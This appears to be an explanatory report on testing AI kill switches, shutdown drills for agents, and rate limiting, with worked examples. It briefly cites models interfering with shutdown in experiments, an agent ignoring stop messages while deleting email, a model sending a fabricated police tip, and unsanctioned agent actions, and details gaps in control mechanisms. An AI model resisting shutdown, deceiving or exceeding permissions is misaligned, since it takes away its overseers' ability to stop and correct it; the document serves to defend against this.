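**A shutdown drill needs an expected result and a time limit.** *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) explains that a chaos experiment starts from a hypothesis that the system can withstand a specific type of failure. The prediction for a shutdown drill should be equally specific, such as "within 20 minutes of the alarm, no server in Europe returns an answer from the new model, and every customer there gets the old one". "The switch works" is too vague to be proved wrong. The organisers should write the prediction down beforehand, because once they have seen a result of 31 minutes, they may persuade themselves that it is acceptable.

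The time limit for a shutdown should depend on how much harm the service can do before it stops. Suppose an assistant can send 100 emails a minute and the company has decided it could survive 2,000 bad ones. The shutdown must then finish within 20 minutes, which the organisers can divide among detecting the problem, deciding to stop the service, issuing the command and spreading it through the system.

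OpenAI's published figures show how unevenly that time can be divided. The two 30-minute targets in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) allow an hour for the alert and the decision. In November 2026, the company announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that Control Room takes at most 35 seconds from the instruction to the end of model output. If every step used its full allowance, Control Room would account for about 1% of the total time.

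A shutdown test needs a defined scope. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Each needs its own test, since stopping one session may use different code and permissions from stopping an account. Google began with the smallest scope in its first DiRT exercises, where teams tested only their own services and caused no disruption. The organisers accepted that some of these tests were not very useful. Later exercises took down the servers that held the company's source code, and then a data centre.

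A live drill may affect more services than its organisers expect. In July 2025, OpenAI made a faulty change to a group of machines that mainly managed low-priority work. The group also managed some of the models serving customers, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search had a high error rate for about 35 minutes. A drill on these "low-priority" machines could have had the same effect. Before a live drill, someone should check which other services share the machines and controls involved.

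**The organisers should set conditions for aborting the test.** These should be numbers that an observer can read off a screen, such as more than 2% of fallback requests failing for three minutes. The organisers should also abort if a real emergency begins. Google requires a technical team from several departments to review each test, along with a plan for reverting it. A central command centre monitors every test and can reverse it. An aborted test does not count as a pass, even if it was well run.

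### Running the drill

**The real on-call person should use the real switch.** The organisers should raise the alarm through the usual channel and let whoever is on duty respond with their own account and laptop. An engineer who built the switch will remember details that the instructions leave out. Google keeps key staff, experts and leaders out of some of its exercises for this reason.

People may also fail to find the instructions at all. At Google, this fault concealed a second, which concealed a third. In the company's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40 callers. On another call, someone put the line on hold, and everyone else had to listen to the music.

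**A meaningful test measures the shutdown from outside the service.** To avoid relying on the dashboard, an observer should use an ordinary customer account on a network the company doesn't run, keep sending requests, and note when the last answer arrives. The observer also needs records from the systems the service acts on, because work already under way can continue after the stop. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an agent has already ordered a payment, and someone has to find out whether it is pending or complete.

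When someone stops a job in Control Room, the software running the job continues but can no longer get output from the model, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). That should prevent the model from making new decisions, but the software may still finish an action the model had already requested. The 35 seconds therefore measure the time to the model's last output, and the last effect could come later.

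The observer should read some of the fallback's answers, because a fallback can return a page without errors and still be useless. Someone else should check that the logs record who gave the command and when, and which machines confirmed it. A log stored only in a server's memory may disappear when the server stops.

Staff should restore a small part of the service first and confirm that it behaves normally before restoring the rest. They should also compare all settings with a copy made before the drill. Knight Capital's costly weekend exercise went wrong during restoration.

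**Staff should record and fix the faults, then repeat the failed part of the test.** *Weathering the Unexpected* warns that tests have almost no value if nobody fixes what they reveal. Each fault needs an owner and a date for the fix. The retest can cover only what failed. If two servers missed the command, for example, staff can send it again without paging anyone at night. But they should recreate the conditions in which it failed, because freshly restarted servers could pass even if the fault remains.

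### What counts as a pass

| Criterion | The drill passes only if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | The last unwanted effect comes within the limit | Clock times of the alarm, decision, command and last effect |
| Completeness | Every server, model copy and queue in scope stops and stays stopped | An independent list of running copies, plus requests from outside |
| Safe state | No task is left half done without anyone knowing | Records from payment, email and database systems |
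| Fallback | Users get the promised substitute, at an acceptable error rate | Sample answers from customer accounts |
| Recovery | The service returns within its own time limit, with no test settings left over | A comparison of settings before and after |
| Preserved evidence | Logs, settings and the model version survive both the stop and the restart | A copy outside the service |

A drill should pass only if it meets all six criteria. Averaging the scores could allow a drill to pass because it stopped the service quickly, even though it lost the evidence investigators would need afterwards.

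Completeness is probably the hardest to establish, because nobody can check a server that is missing from the list. The list therefore has to come from a source other than the shutdown system, such as electricity use, cloud bills or a network scan. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks whether any models are running outside Control Room. Such a check could have found the copy the company overlooked in July.

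Cutting the power ends the danger quickly but may erase the record of what the model was doing. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, a bill in the US Congress would require companies under an emergency order to keep the model's weights and activity data for investigators. A drill can show whether staff have time to save these before they cut the power.

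### A drill with 40 servers

In this invented example, a company runs a chatbot on 40 servers, each sending 120 responses a minute. The company allows 20 minutes from the alarm to the last response.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm sounds |
| 15 | The on-call engineer gives the stop command |
| 16 | 38 servers have stopped, and the dashboard reports success |
| 20 | The time limit passes |
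| 31 | The last two servers stop |

The last two servers were using an old copy of the configuration and did not receive the command until they loaded a new one. From minute 16 to minute 31, they sent 2 × 120 × 15 = 3,600 responses. Stopping took 31 minutes, 16 of them after the command, so the drill failed by 11 minutes. A company that relied on its dashboard would have recorded a stopping time of 16 minutes and a pass.

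The fault would be easy to overlook on a graph because total traffic fell 95%, from 4,800 responses a minute to 240, and the remaining line could look like zero. A few requests from outside might also miss it. If the gateway still spreads requests evenly over all 40 servers, each request has a one in 20 chance of reaching a server that is still running. An observer who sends one request a minute for those 15 minutes has a 46% chance (0.95 to the power of 15) of never reaching one. It takes 59 requests to bring that chance below 5%, which an observer sending one a second would complete within a minute.

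The company has two things to fix. The stale settings caused the failure, because the drill would have passed if the last two servers had stopped by minute 20. But the engineer also took 15 of the 20 minutes to decide, which left only five for everything else. If the company fixes only the servers, a slightly more confusing alarm could make the next drill fail too.

### Making the conditions harder

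A drill on a calm afternoon with everyone at work is a reasonable start. Real emergencies often disable some of what responders rely on, so later drills should do the same on purpose.

Google did this by simulating an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View. The organisers took down a data centre in the area and, because the earthquake was supposed to be so close, also disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to their own workstations, but this failed because the headquarters was disconnected. The loss of the data centre also broke the login systems in ways few people had expected, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Those teams could not have used a kill switch that needed the same login. Organisers of a shutdown test can check for this problem by blocking the on-call person's normal login and seeing whether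 they can still stop the service.

The same exercise showed what happens when the usual people are absent. A system for tracking approvals was moved to another site, but the only people who could approve anything or change the list of approvers were in Mountain View. In another scenario, a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel for its generators without its normal approvers. The staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card. Organisers of a shutdown drill can simulate such absences by telling the chief engineer and the usual decision-maker not to answer their phones.

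A stop command can't get to a region that is unreachable. To handle this, each server can be given a permission to run that expires unless the central system renews it, so a server that loses contact stops by itself. Control Room follows a related principle, in which engines check that a job has permission before they produce output and refuse all requests if Control Room is unavailable. The Insider reports that this refusal already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models in November, with the rest due to follow within days. A drill can test whether servers stop when they lose contact by cutting the connection to a few of them and timing how long they continue.

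Permissions that expire sooner allow a faster shutdown but put more load on the system. In a hypothetical system with 10,000 servers, renewing each server's permission every 30 seconds takes about 333 checks a second, and renewing it every second takes 10,000. OpenAI attributes its 35-second delay to a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions so the system can handle the volume of requests. It says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

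Heavy load slows the stop path in other ways. Monitoring can fall behind, as Knight Capital's did on the morning of its losses. The stop can also add traffic, because many customers' programs resend refused requests. If each request is retried three times, a fallback that can handle normal traffic may receive up to four times as much. It is safer to test this on a copy of the service with artificial traffic before trying a small live stop at a busy hour.

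Stale settings are easier to arrange. The organisers can leave an old configuration on one server, give the stop command and see whether anyone notices that this server hasn't stopped. This tests the confirmation step directly, because the organisers know beforehand which server will keep running.

The organisers should add these conditions one at a time, so that they can tell what caused a failure. Once the service has passed each one on its own, they should combine a few. For instance, a regional network failure could take down the login and cut off the expert at the same time.

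### Keeping the switch independent

A shutdown switch must not depend on the system it stops. Suppose a company puts its shutdown page behind the same gateway as its chatbot. If a flood of requests overwhelms the gateway, the operators lose access to the page just when they need it. If they close the gateway as the first step of a shutdown, they may lock themselves out before the second. The dependence can also be less direct, such as when on-call staff look up the shutdown instructions using an assistant built on the same model.

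OpenAI's researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so the company built Control Room to stop jobs without relying on that code. It put the control in the software that runs the models, which has fewer and more uniform parts. A job that ignores a stop request still can't get any output, though a stopped job could continue if that software failed to refuse its requests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in guidance summarised by Gulf News, says that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models. These measures would provide a second way to stop if the first failed.

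OpenAI reported the 35-second figure itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has not disclosed independent results for the system under different operating conditions, or how often it has used it to end jobs. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models that serve its customers, and the 35-second figure does not measure how fast those are.

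To check whether the shutdown path works independently of other systems, staff can list everything the on-call person uses during a stop, including the phone network, the password manager and the chat program. They can then disable each item in turn, on a copy if necessary, and try the switch again. Most of the unexpected dependencies will probably be office tools that nobody thinks of as part of the service.

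The switch also has to work only for authorised people. Otherwise, an attacker could take the service down at will, or a careless employee could do so by accident. The organisers should try to operate it using an ordinary employee's account, the account of a former on-call team member, a customer's access key and the AI service's own credentials. Each attempt should fail, appear in the logs and alert someone. They should test the restart control in the same way, because an unauthorised restart during an emergency could be worse than an unauthorised stop.

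Strict access controls make a legitimate shutdown harder. If a company requires two people to approve a shutdown, and each independently has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, there is only an 81% chance that both will. An emergency account outside the normal login system, such as one unlocked with a physical key kept in a safe at each office, solves part of the problem. The account needs its own tests, including a check of whether using it sets off an alarm.

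### Do live drills harm users?

Shutdown drills can themselves cause disruption. Google's DiRT exercises have caused accidental outages and some loss of revenue, and they occupy hundreds of staff for several days. Cloudflare's outage began when engineers used a kill switch on a tool that was doing no harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt customers' work overnight. He meant real shutdowns, but a badly planned drill could do the same on a smaller scale.

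A copy of the service is good for practising the steps of a shutdown and for trying dangerous conditions, but rehearsing only on a copy will miss faults that exist only in production. According to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, engineers usually run chaos experiments on live systems because the scale and complexity of production are very hard to reproduce. Google found that its test environments sometimes had significantly different settings from the live ones. In the 40-server example, a newly built copy would have had up-to-date settings on every machine, so the rehearsal would have passed.

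A live drill is much safer with a small scope, quiet hours and abort rules. Suppose the invented company stops four of its 40 servers for five minutes. At 120 responses per server per minute, the drill diverts 2,400 responses to the fallback. If 2% of those fail, 48 users see an error and have to try again. The two stale servers sent 3,600 responses after the dashboard had shown success. If those responses were harmful enough to justify a shutdown, finding the fault is well worth 48 errors.

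But a small drill might miss it. If the company picks the four servers at random, it has about a 19% chance of including either of the two with stale settings. Choosing a different four each time would cover all 40 in ten drills. The company could also send a harmless test setting to every server and require each one to report the value it received. That checks whether commands reach the whole service without stopping anything, but not whether each server would shut down on a real stop command. Similarly, a drill at four in the morning protects users but reveals little about a stop under heavy load.

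Google also avoids some pointless harm. If a team already knows that its service would not survive a test, the organisers leave the service running and record a failure. A team that is confident of passing still has to go through the test.

Some services, which might include an AI system that helps direct ambulances, have no fallback and too many users to stop safely for even a short test. The company should build a fallback before it runs a live drill, and practise on a copy until then. It should also record the missing fallback as a serious fault in the stop path, because if a planned five-minute stop is too risky even with every expert standing by, the person on call will be very reluctant to stop the service in a real emergency.

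## What changes when the service is an agent that acts?

Shutting down a chatbot's servers usually stops everything that needs stopping. An agent also sends commands to other systems, such as a bank or a mail server, and those systems can keep carrying out the commands after the model has stopped.

### What keeps running

A hypothetical wholesaler uses a team of agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. A coordinator agent divides the work among helper agents, which read invoices, correct supplier records, send emails and order payments. At 15:00 an operator stops the coordinator.

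Pressing the stop button does not halt payments that the bank has already accepted. Payment orders in the wholesaler's queue also go ahead, because ordinary software empties the queue and has no link to the button. A reminder that an agent scheduled for 18:00 still goes out. The helpers keep working through their invoices because the stop command has not reached them. Software that restarts crashed programs may detect that the coordinator is missing and start a new one, which picks up the saved task list. Every access key the agents held still works, for them or for any other program with a copy.

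Sub-agents also make it harder to wait for in-flight work to finish. Once the gateway closes, a chatbot's backlog can only shrink, but an agent that is still running can add jobs to the queue or start more agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national agencies, notes that agents may create sub-agents and follow long chains of delegation that operators cannot always see.

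Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military case. An operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen confirms the order. But a helper agent keeps sending changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

### Four places to stop an agent

| Where the operator intervenes | What may keep running | How to test it |
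|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | Everything, if the message never arrives or the model does not follow it | Send the message during a long, harmless job and count the tool calls that follow |
| Harness | Commands already sent, programs the agent started elsewhere, helpers with their own harness, automatic restarts | End the harness mid-task and keep watching for longer than a restart takes |
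| Credentials | The model and harness, sessions already open, services that do not recheck | Revoke every credential, then try each one against every service |
| Network access | Work on the agent's own machine, jobs that outside systems have accepted | Attempt connections from the agent's machine and look for traffic at the gateway |

A message is the gentlest of these and lets the agent finish a step cleanly, but it is also the least reliable. Summer Yue's messages did not stop the agent that was deleting her email. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone. Financial Express reported controlled experiments in which some models interfered with a shutdown, although these do not show that deployed systems would do so. A stop must therefore work without the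 model's cooperation. The operator can still send a message first and give the agent, say, 20 seconds to finish its step, as long as a stop at one of the other places follows automatically.

The harness carries out the model's tool calls, so stopping the harness stops those calls whatever text the model produces. But if the agent has used a tool to start a program on another server, that program can keep running after the harness stops. An agent that can write to the harness's machine might also change the harness's settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises separating the agent's working environment from the supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model. This separation would reduce the risk of the agent changing those settings.

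Revoking an agent's credentials takes effect at the service that receives its requests. A bank will refuse the agent's order even if the model and harness are still running, but only if the revocation has reached the bank's system. Many access tokens carry an expiry time and a signature that the receiving system can verify without contacting the issuer. This saves time, but a token that the issuer cancels at 15:00 may keep working until it expires at 15:45. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar weakness, in which a system checks an agent's permissions once at start-up and then relies on an out-of-date "allow". They recommend checking each request with a central service instead.

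Shared credentials make it hard to stop only the agents. If the wholesaler's agents and its accounting software all log in with one key, revoking it also stops the accounts department's work, so the on-call engineer may hesitate to revoke it. Giving the agents separate identities avoids this. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that IT staff should list all their agents and divide them into small groups. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, would also list the service accounts an agent uses and the tokens through which it delegates work. Testers need these lists to know which credentials to test.

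Cutting network access can stop an agent even if the list of its credentials is incomplete. It can also separate the harness from the model, so the agent receives no new decisions. OpenAI's Control Room has roughly this effect when it refuses a job's requests for output. But a disconnected agent may still delete files on its own machine, and stopping an agent that works through several connected services may take several cuts. Participants in a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that isolating a single machine may not be enough in such cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

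An emergency stop should combine several methods, since each one leaves something running. If operators block new tool calls and revoke credentials before they end the agent's processes, the agent can do little more in the meantime, and investigators can still examine what it was working on. Staff also need their own accounts to cancel pending work and undo the agent's actions, because the agent's credentials will no longer work.

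### Fifty agents that miss the stop

Suppose the wholesaler has 50 helpers, each making four tool calls a minute with credentials that last 60 minutes. When a credential expires and the agent requests a new one, the issuing system checks whether the agent may still work. It doesn't check at any other time. The stop command reaches the coordinator but none of the helpers.

Together the helpers make 200 calls a minute. If the stop comes at a random point in each credential's life, the credentials have 30 minutes left on average, so the team makes 200 × 30 = 6,000 more calls. In the worst case, every agent renewed its credential just before the stop, and the team makes 200 × 60 = 12,000 more calls. The dashboard may show that the coordinator stopped within a second even while these calls continue.

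The result of a drill depends heavily on when the agents started. If they started at scattered times, the differences largely cancel out, and the total will usually fall between 5,000 and 7,000 calls. If the coordinator started all 50 at once, their credentials expire together, and the total could be anything from zero to 12,000. A drill that began five minutes before expiry would count only 1,000 calls. To measure the worst case, testers should give the stop command just after the agents renew their credentials.

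| How often the issuer checks each agent | Average calls after the stop | Most calls after the stop | Checks per hour in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 minutes | 6,000 | 12,000 | 50 |
| Every 15 minutes | 1,500 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Every 5 minutes | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |
| At every call | Only calls in progress | Only calls in progress | 12,000 |

Checking every call takes 240 times as many checks as checking once an hour, but that is only about three a second, which ordinary software can easily handle. A service with far more agents might check every payment and accept a five-minute credential for simple lookups.

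All these totals depend on the issuer refusing to renew credentials after the stop. If the stop command never reaches the issuer, the agents receive new credentials every hour and the number of calls has no upper limit. Testers can easily check for this by stopping one agent and requesting a renewal in its name.

### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a test that would expose those 50 agents. In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders its agents to stop, then confirms that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. The article recommends that organisations give agents no system access until they are sure the agents will stop on command, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

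An agent can pass one half of this test and fail the other. An agent that has lost its access but is still running may keep retrying and resume its old task as soon as staff restore the credentials. One that has stopped but kept its access does no harm until something restarts it or another program uses its key.

The article calls for testing agents as a team and cites the attack on Hugging Face. An ordinary business is more likely to encounter a routine fault. Software that manages a team of agents may reassign a task when one agent fails. If an operator stops a single agent because it is making unwanted payments, the software could pass its invoices to another agent, and the payments would continue. Testing the first agent alone would not reveal this.

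Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a drill in enough detail to carry it out. An authorised employee of a broadband provider asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, such as a pending notice to a supplier and a queued update to a customer's account. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

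The agent in Tsipursky's drill has a credential that expires at the end of a maintenance window, and any task it delegates has the same limits. The employee must withdraw permission well before the window closes. Otherwise the credential could expire on its own, and the drill would pass without testing revocation.

The wholesaler's drill would need all 50 helpers working on dummy invoices and a test bank account. After the stop, the testers would compare the list of agents with the processes actually running, try the old credentials from another machine, and check whether the model provider is still charging for tokens. They could also leave a dummy invoice in the queue, since a stopped team should not process it.

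Staff running a drill have to keep watching until every timer has run out, because a drill that ends at 15:30 cannot catch a reminder due at 18:00. For jobs that run once a week, staff can set the clock forward on a copy of the system.

A drill on dummy invoices may not predict how the model will behave in a real emergency. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. This matters most when stopping the agent depends on the model following a message. If the agent's bank key is revoked instead, the bank will refuse it however the model behaves.

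### Which actions finished, and what can staff undo?

Once the agents have stopped, staff have to find out what the agents did. Suppose the wholesaler's helpers made 6,000 calls after 15:00, split in these invented proportions.

| Calls after the stop | What the records show | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lookups | The agents received data | Check whether any of it left the company |
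| 600 changes to supplier records | The database saved new values | Restore the old values one by one |
| 300 emails | Suppliers received them | Send corrections |
| 70 payments | The bank completed them | Ask for the money back |
| 20 payments | The bank has not sent them yet | Cancel them |
| 10 payments | The harness sent the order but has no reply | Look up each order at the bank |

Staff should start with the 20 pending payments, because they can cancel these only for a short time. If the bank sends its payments at 17:00, a team that works through the table from the top will probably reach them too late.

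The bank may have completed the ten payments that got no reply, so sending them again could pay the suppliers twice. To prevent this, the harness can give every payment order a unique reference that the bank uses to reject duplicates.

Restoring the whole database from a 14:59 backup would quickly recover the 600 records, but it would also erase every change human staff had made since. Undoing only the agents' changes requires a log of the old values and a check that nobody has since edited the same records.

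An agent's own summary of its work is not enough to establish what it did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises treating the summary as a claim and relying on logs that the receiving systems create and the agent cannot alter. For payments, this means comparing the harness's list of orders with the bank's statement. An order that appears only on the statement may mean that an agent was working outside the harness.

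An agent's logs have to be kept long enough to investigate incidents that are discovered late. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that a fabricated tip one of its models sent to police in Philadelphia on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the incident left to examine.

Tracing the effects of agents' actions can also take much longer than stopping the agents. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) contained an incident with its own test agents within about an hour of discovering it. It then investigated 122 runs and identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of them.

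Companies can reduce the number of irreversible actions beforehand. The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval for high-impact ones. If the wholesaler had required a person to approve every payment, the 100 payment orders would have been held for approval, and staff could have deleted them.

A shutdown drill should include undoing some of the agents' actions. Staff can time how long it takes to cancel a pending test payment and to restore a few altered records. They should also clear the queue before restarting the agents, which may otherwise carry out the instructions that led to the shutdown.

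### What the national agencies advise

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance it had written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Several of the agencies' measures would make an agent easier to stop. Besides separate identities and expiring credentials, they recommend that organisations keep a register of agents, compare it periodically with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent not on it. In the 50-agent example, that comparison could reveal helpers still at work after the coordinator had stopped. The agencies also want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

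The joint guidance is less specific about testing. It recommends that organisations develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. A company could arguably satisfy this with a tabletop discussion in which nobody revokes a real credential. The NCSC's own summary, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, usefully adds that before deploying an agent, teams must decide who can stop it if something goes wrong.

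On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. If ending the agent's process is not enough, they should be able to cut its network and model access, as described earlier. Turner reports two recommendations for credentials. Each credential should have the shortest workable lifetime, and a proxy can add it to the agent's requests so that the agent never holds a copy. If all requests go through that proxy, operators can stop them in one place.

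The NCSC also suggests starting autonomous work during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending it to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. A successful stop drill at night would be a sensible condition for extending the hours. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

NIST, the NSA and CISA followed on 16 October with ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills and ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity among the practices. Operators should also find and restrict ways an agent's activity could later relaunch or regain access. Before restarting agents, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard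 USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company that only deploys agents could sensibly adopt the same check.

Agents should also be shut down when an organisation no longer uses them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes the secure shutdown of individual agents in its standard for retiring government AI systems. A forgotten agent that still has a valid key would be easy to miss in an emergency.

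### Kill-switch products

Several ready-made kill switches for agents were on sale by late 2026, including MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch. CrowdStrike says its AI Kill Switch can terminate an agent where it runs, stop it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network (Cybernews, *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). JetStream Security's product instead revokes one agent's permissions and, the company says, leaves all others running. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026), staff can reverse the stop, and the product records every action with a timestamp.

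These are the vendors' own claims, and neither Cybernews nor Help Net Security cites an independent test of the product it describes. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, which also sells security products, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop or proving afterwards what it did.

A buyer can test some of the claims easily. To check JetStream's claim, staff could let two agents use the same tool, stop one and see whether the other continues. To check CrowdStrike's claim, they could terminate an agent and try to restart it under another name or on another machine. They should include an agent that runs on a supplier's computers, because software on the buyer's own machines may not be able to reach it. They should also include a queued payment, because CrowdStrike's and JetStream's published product descriptions do not explain what happens to orders that another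 system has already accepted.

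## How are rate limits tested?

A rate limit is easier to trigger than a kill switch, because anyone with an ordinary account can send too many requests and see whether the service refuses some. But two services that both advertise 100 requests a minute can allow bursts of very different sizes, so testers need to know how each service counts requests before they can tell a fault from normal behaviour.

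### How a limiter counts

A fixed-window limiter counts each customer's requests, refuses further requests once the count reaches 100, and resets the count to zero at the start of every minute. A customer who sends 100 requests at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:00 gets all 200 through within about two seconds without exceeding the limit in either minute.

A sliding window closes that gap by always counting the past 60 seconds. At 12:01:00 the limiter still counts the 100 requests from a second earlier, so it refuses new ones until 12:01:59. An exact count requires storing the time of every request, which takes a lot of memory for heavy users, so engineers often estimate it from two counters, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute. Fifteen seconds into a minute, the past 60 seconds include three quarters of the previous minute. If the customer sent 80 requests in that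 minute and 30 since, the estimate is 0.75 × 80 + 30 = 90, and the limiter admits ten more before reaching the limit of 100. But if all 80 came in the last few seconds of the previous minute, the true count is 110.

A token bucket holds permits, which engineers also call tokens. Each request uses up one permit, and the limiter refuses requests while the bucket is empty. It adds new permits at a steady rate r until the bucket reaches its capacity B. In a period of length t, a customer can send at most B + rt requests, using the B permits in a full bucket and the rt permits added meanwhile. If r is 100 a minute, a price list could describe the limit as "100 requests a minute" whether B is 100 or 1. If B is 100, a customer can send 200 requests in the first minute and 100 in each minute after that. If B is 1, at most 101 requests fit into any minute, and the second of two simultaneous requests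 fails.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation for the Claude models describes a token bucket and notes that the company might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. So a tester who sends 60 requests at once and has some rejected has not necessarily found a fault.

These figures hold only if the service keeps a single counter for each customer. If ten servers count separately, each admits 100 requests a minute, and a customer whose traffic reaches all ten can send 1,000. A test from one laptop may miss this, because many gateways send every request on a connection to the same server. Testers should open many connections, preferably from several networks.

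### Why counting requests is not enough for AI

A request to a language model may ask for a single word or for a summary of every clause in a 300-page contract, so providers cap tokens (from here on, word fragments again) as well as requests. Under the lowest standard limits that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5.5 in December 2026, a customer could send 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A customer whose requests average more than 500 input tokens or 100 output tokens will reach a token cap first. For Claude Fable 5.2, those thresholds are 125 and 25, and few useful answers fit into 25 tokens. A load test that sends thousands of one-word greetings would therefore test the request cap, which real customers are least likely to reach.

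Repeating one long prompt can also mislead testers, because Anthropic's standard input caps don't count tokens that the model reads from a cache, a stored copy of text it has already processed. A customer with a cap of 2 million tokens a minute can send 10 million if 80% of them come from the cache.

A rate limiter has to admit or reject a request before the length of the answer is known. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company counts the larger of the maximum length set by the customer and an estimate based on the length of the request. A customer who allows 4,000 tokens for answers that usually need 200 can therefore reach the limit after using only a small part of it. Anthropic ignores the customer's maximum and counts output tokens as the model produces them. This is more generous, but the limiter can count a request's output only after admitting the request. If a customer starts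 1,000 requests within a few seconds and each answer runs to 2,000 tokens, the total is 2 million tokens, five times the output cap for Opus 5.5. The service must then either interrupt answers or exceed the cap, and Anthropic's documentation does not explain which happens. Customers should therefore test whether their software can handle an incomplete answer.

Agents can also repeat an expensive mistake all night without sending requests especially fast. For example, an agent stuck in a loop might make ten calls a minute, each with 100,000 input tokens. The loop would use 1 million tokens a minute, well within both the request cap and the token cap for Opus 5.5. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, it would cost $300 an hour. Only a cap on spending or on the agent's steps would stop it.

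A single user request can also set off "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes", according to Eilon Cohen, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs. He recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, and caps on concurrent operations.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, part of the non-profit's list of security risks, covers both overload and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of a service that pays per use. Its remedies include rate limits, timeouts and caps on the number of queued actions. In the edition that OWASP (2026) published in August, the risk rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The new entry recommends cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers on individual agents, and Invicti concludes that limiting requests alone is no longer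 enough. The ranking is based three quarters on votes by security practitioners and one quarter on incident data, so the rise may mainly reflect what practitioners worry about. The looping agent shows why counting tokens is useful regardless of the ranking.

### The basic tests

The tests below use a cap of 100 requests a minute. Customers can run most of them with fewer requests by first setting a lower cap for a test account. For example, 11 requests in a minute exceed a cap of ten.

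| Test | What the tester does | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Around the limit | Sends 99, 100 and 101 evenly spaced requests, in separate runs | A cap with the wrong value, or one that nobody switched on |
| Burst at a boundary | Sends 100 requests just before the minute changes and 100 just after | A fixed window that admits twice the limit |
| Many connections | Sends 1,000 requests from several networks | Servers that count separately |
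| Many accounts | Runs 50 accounts at 90% of the limit each | No cap on the total |
| Separate caps | Sends a few huge prompts, then many tiny ones, then holds many long answers open | A token or concurrency cap that has no effect |
| Two customers | Floods the service from one account and sends a steady trickle from another | A surge that slows or blocks other customers |
| Lost counter | Disconnects the shared counter on a copy of the service | A limiter that admits or refuses everything |
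| Emergency cut | Lowers the cap under load and times the effect | Servers that are slow to apply it, and work that continues |

The test of separate caps needs long answers because the number of requests in progress at once depends on how long each one takes. If 240 requests arrive each minute and each takes 30 seconds, about 120 are in progress at any moment. If each takes 60 seconds, that number doubles, even though customers are sending requests at the same rate. A service can therefore run out of capacity while all its customers stay within their rate limits.

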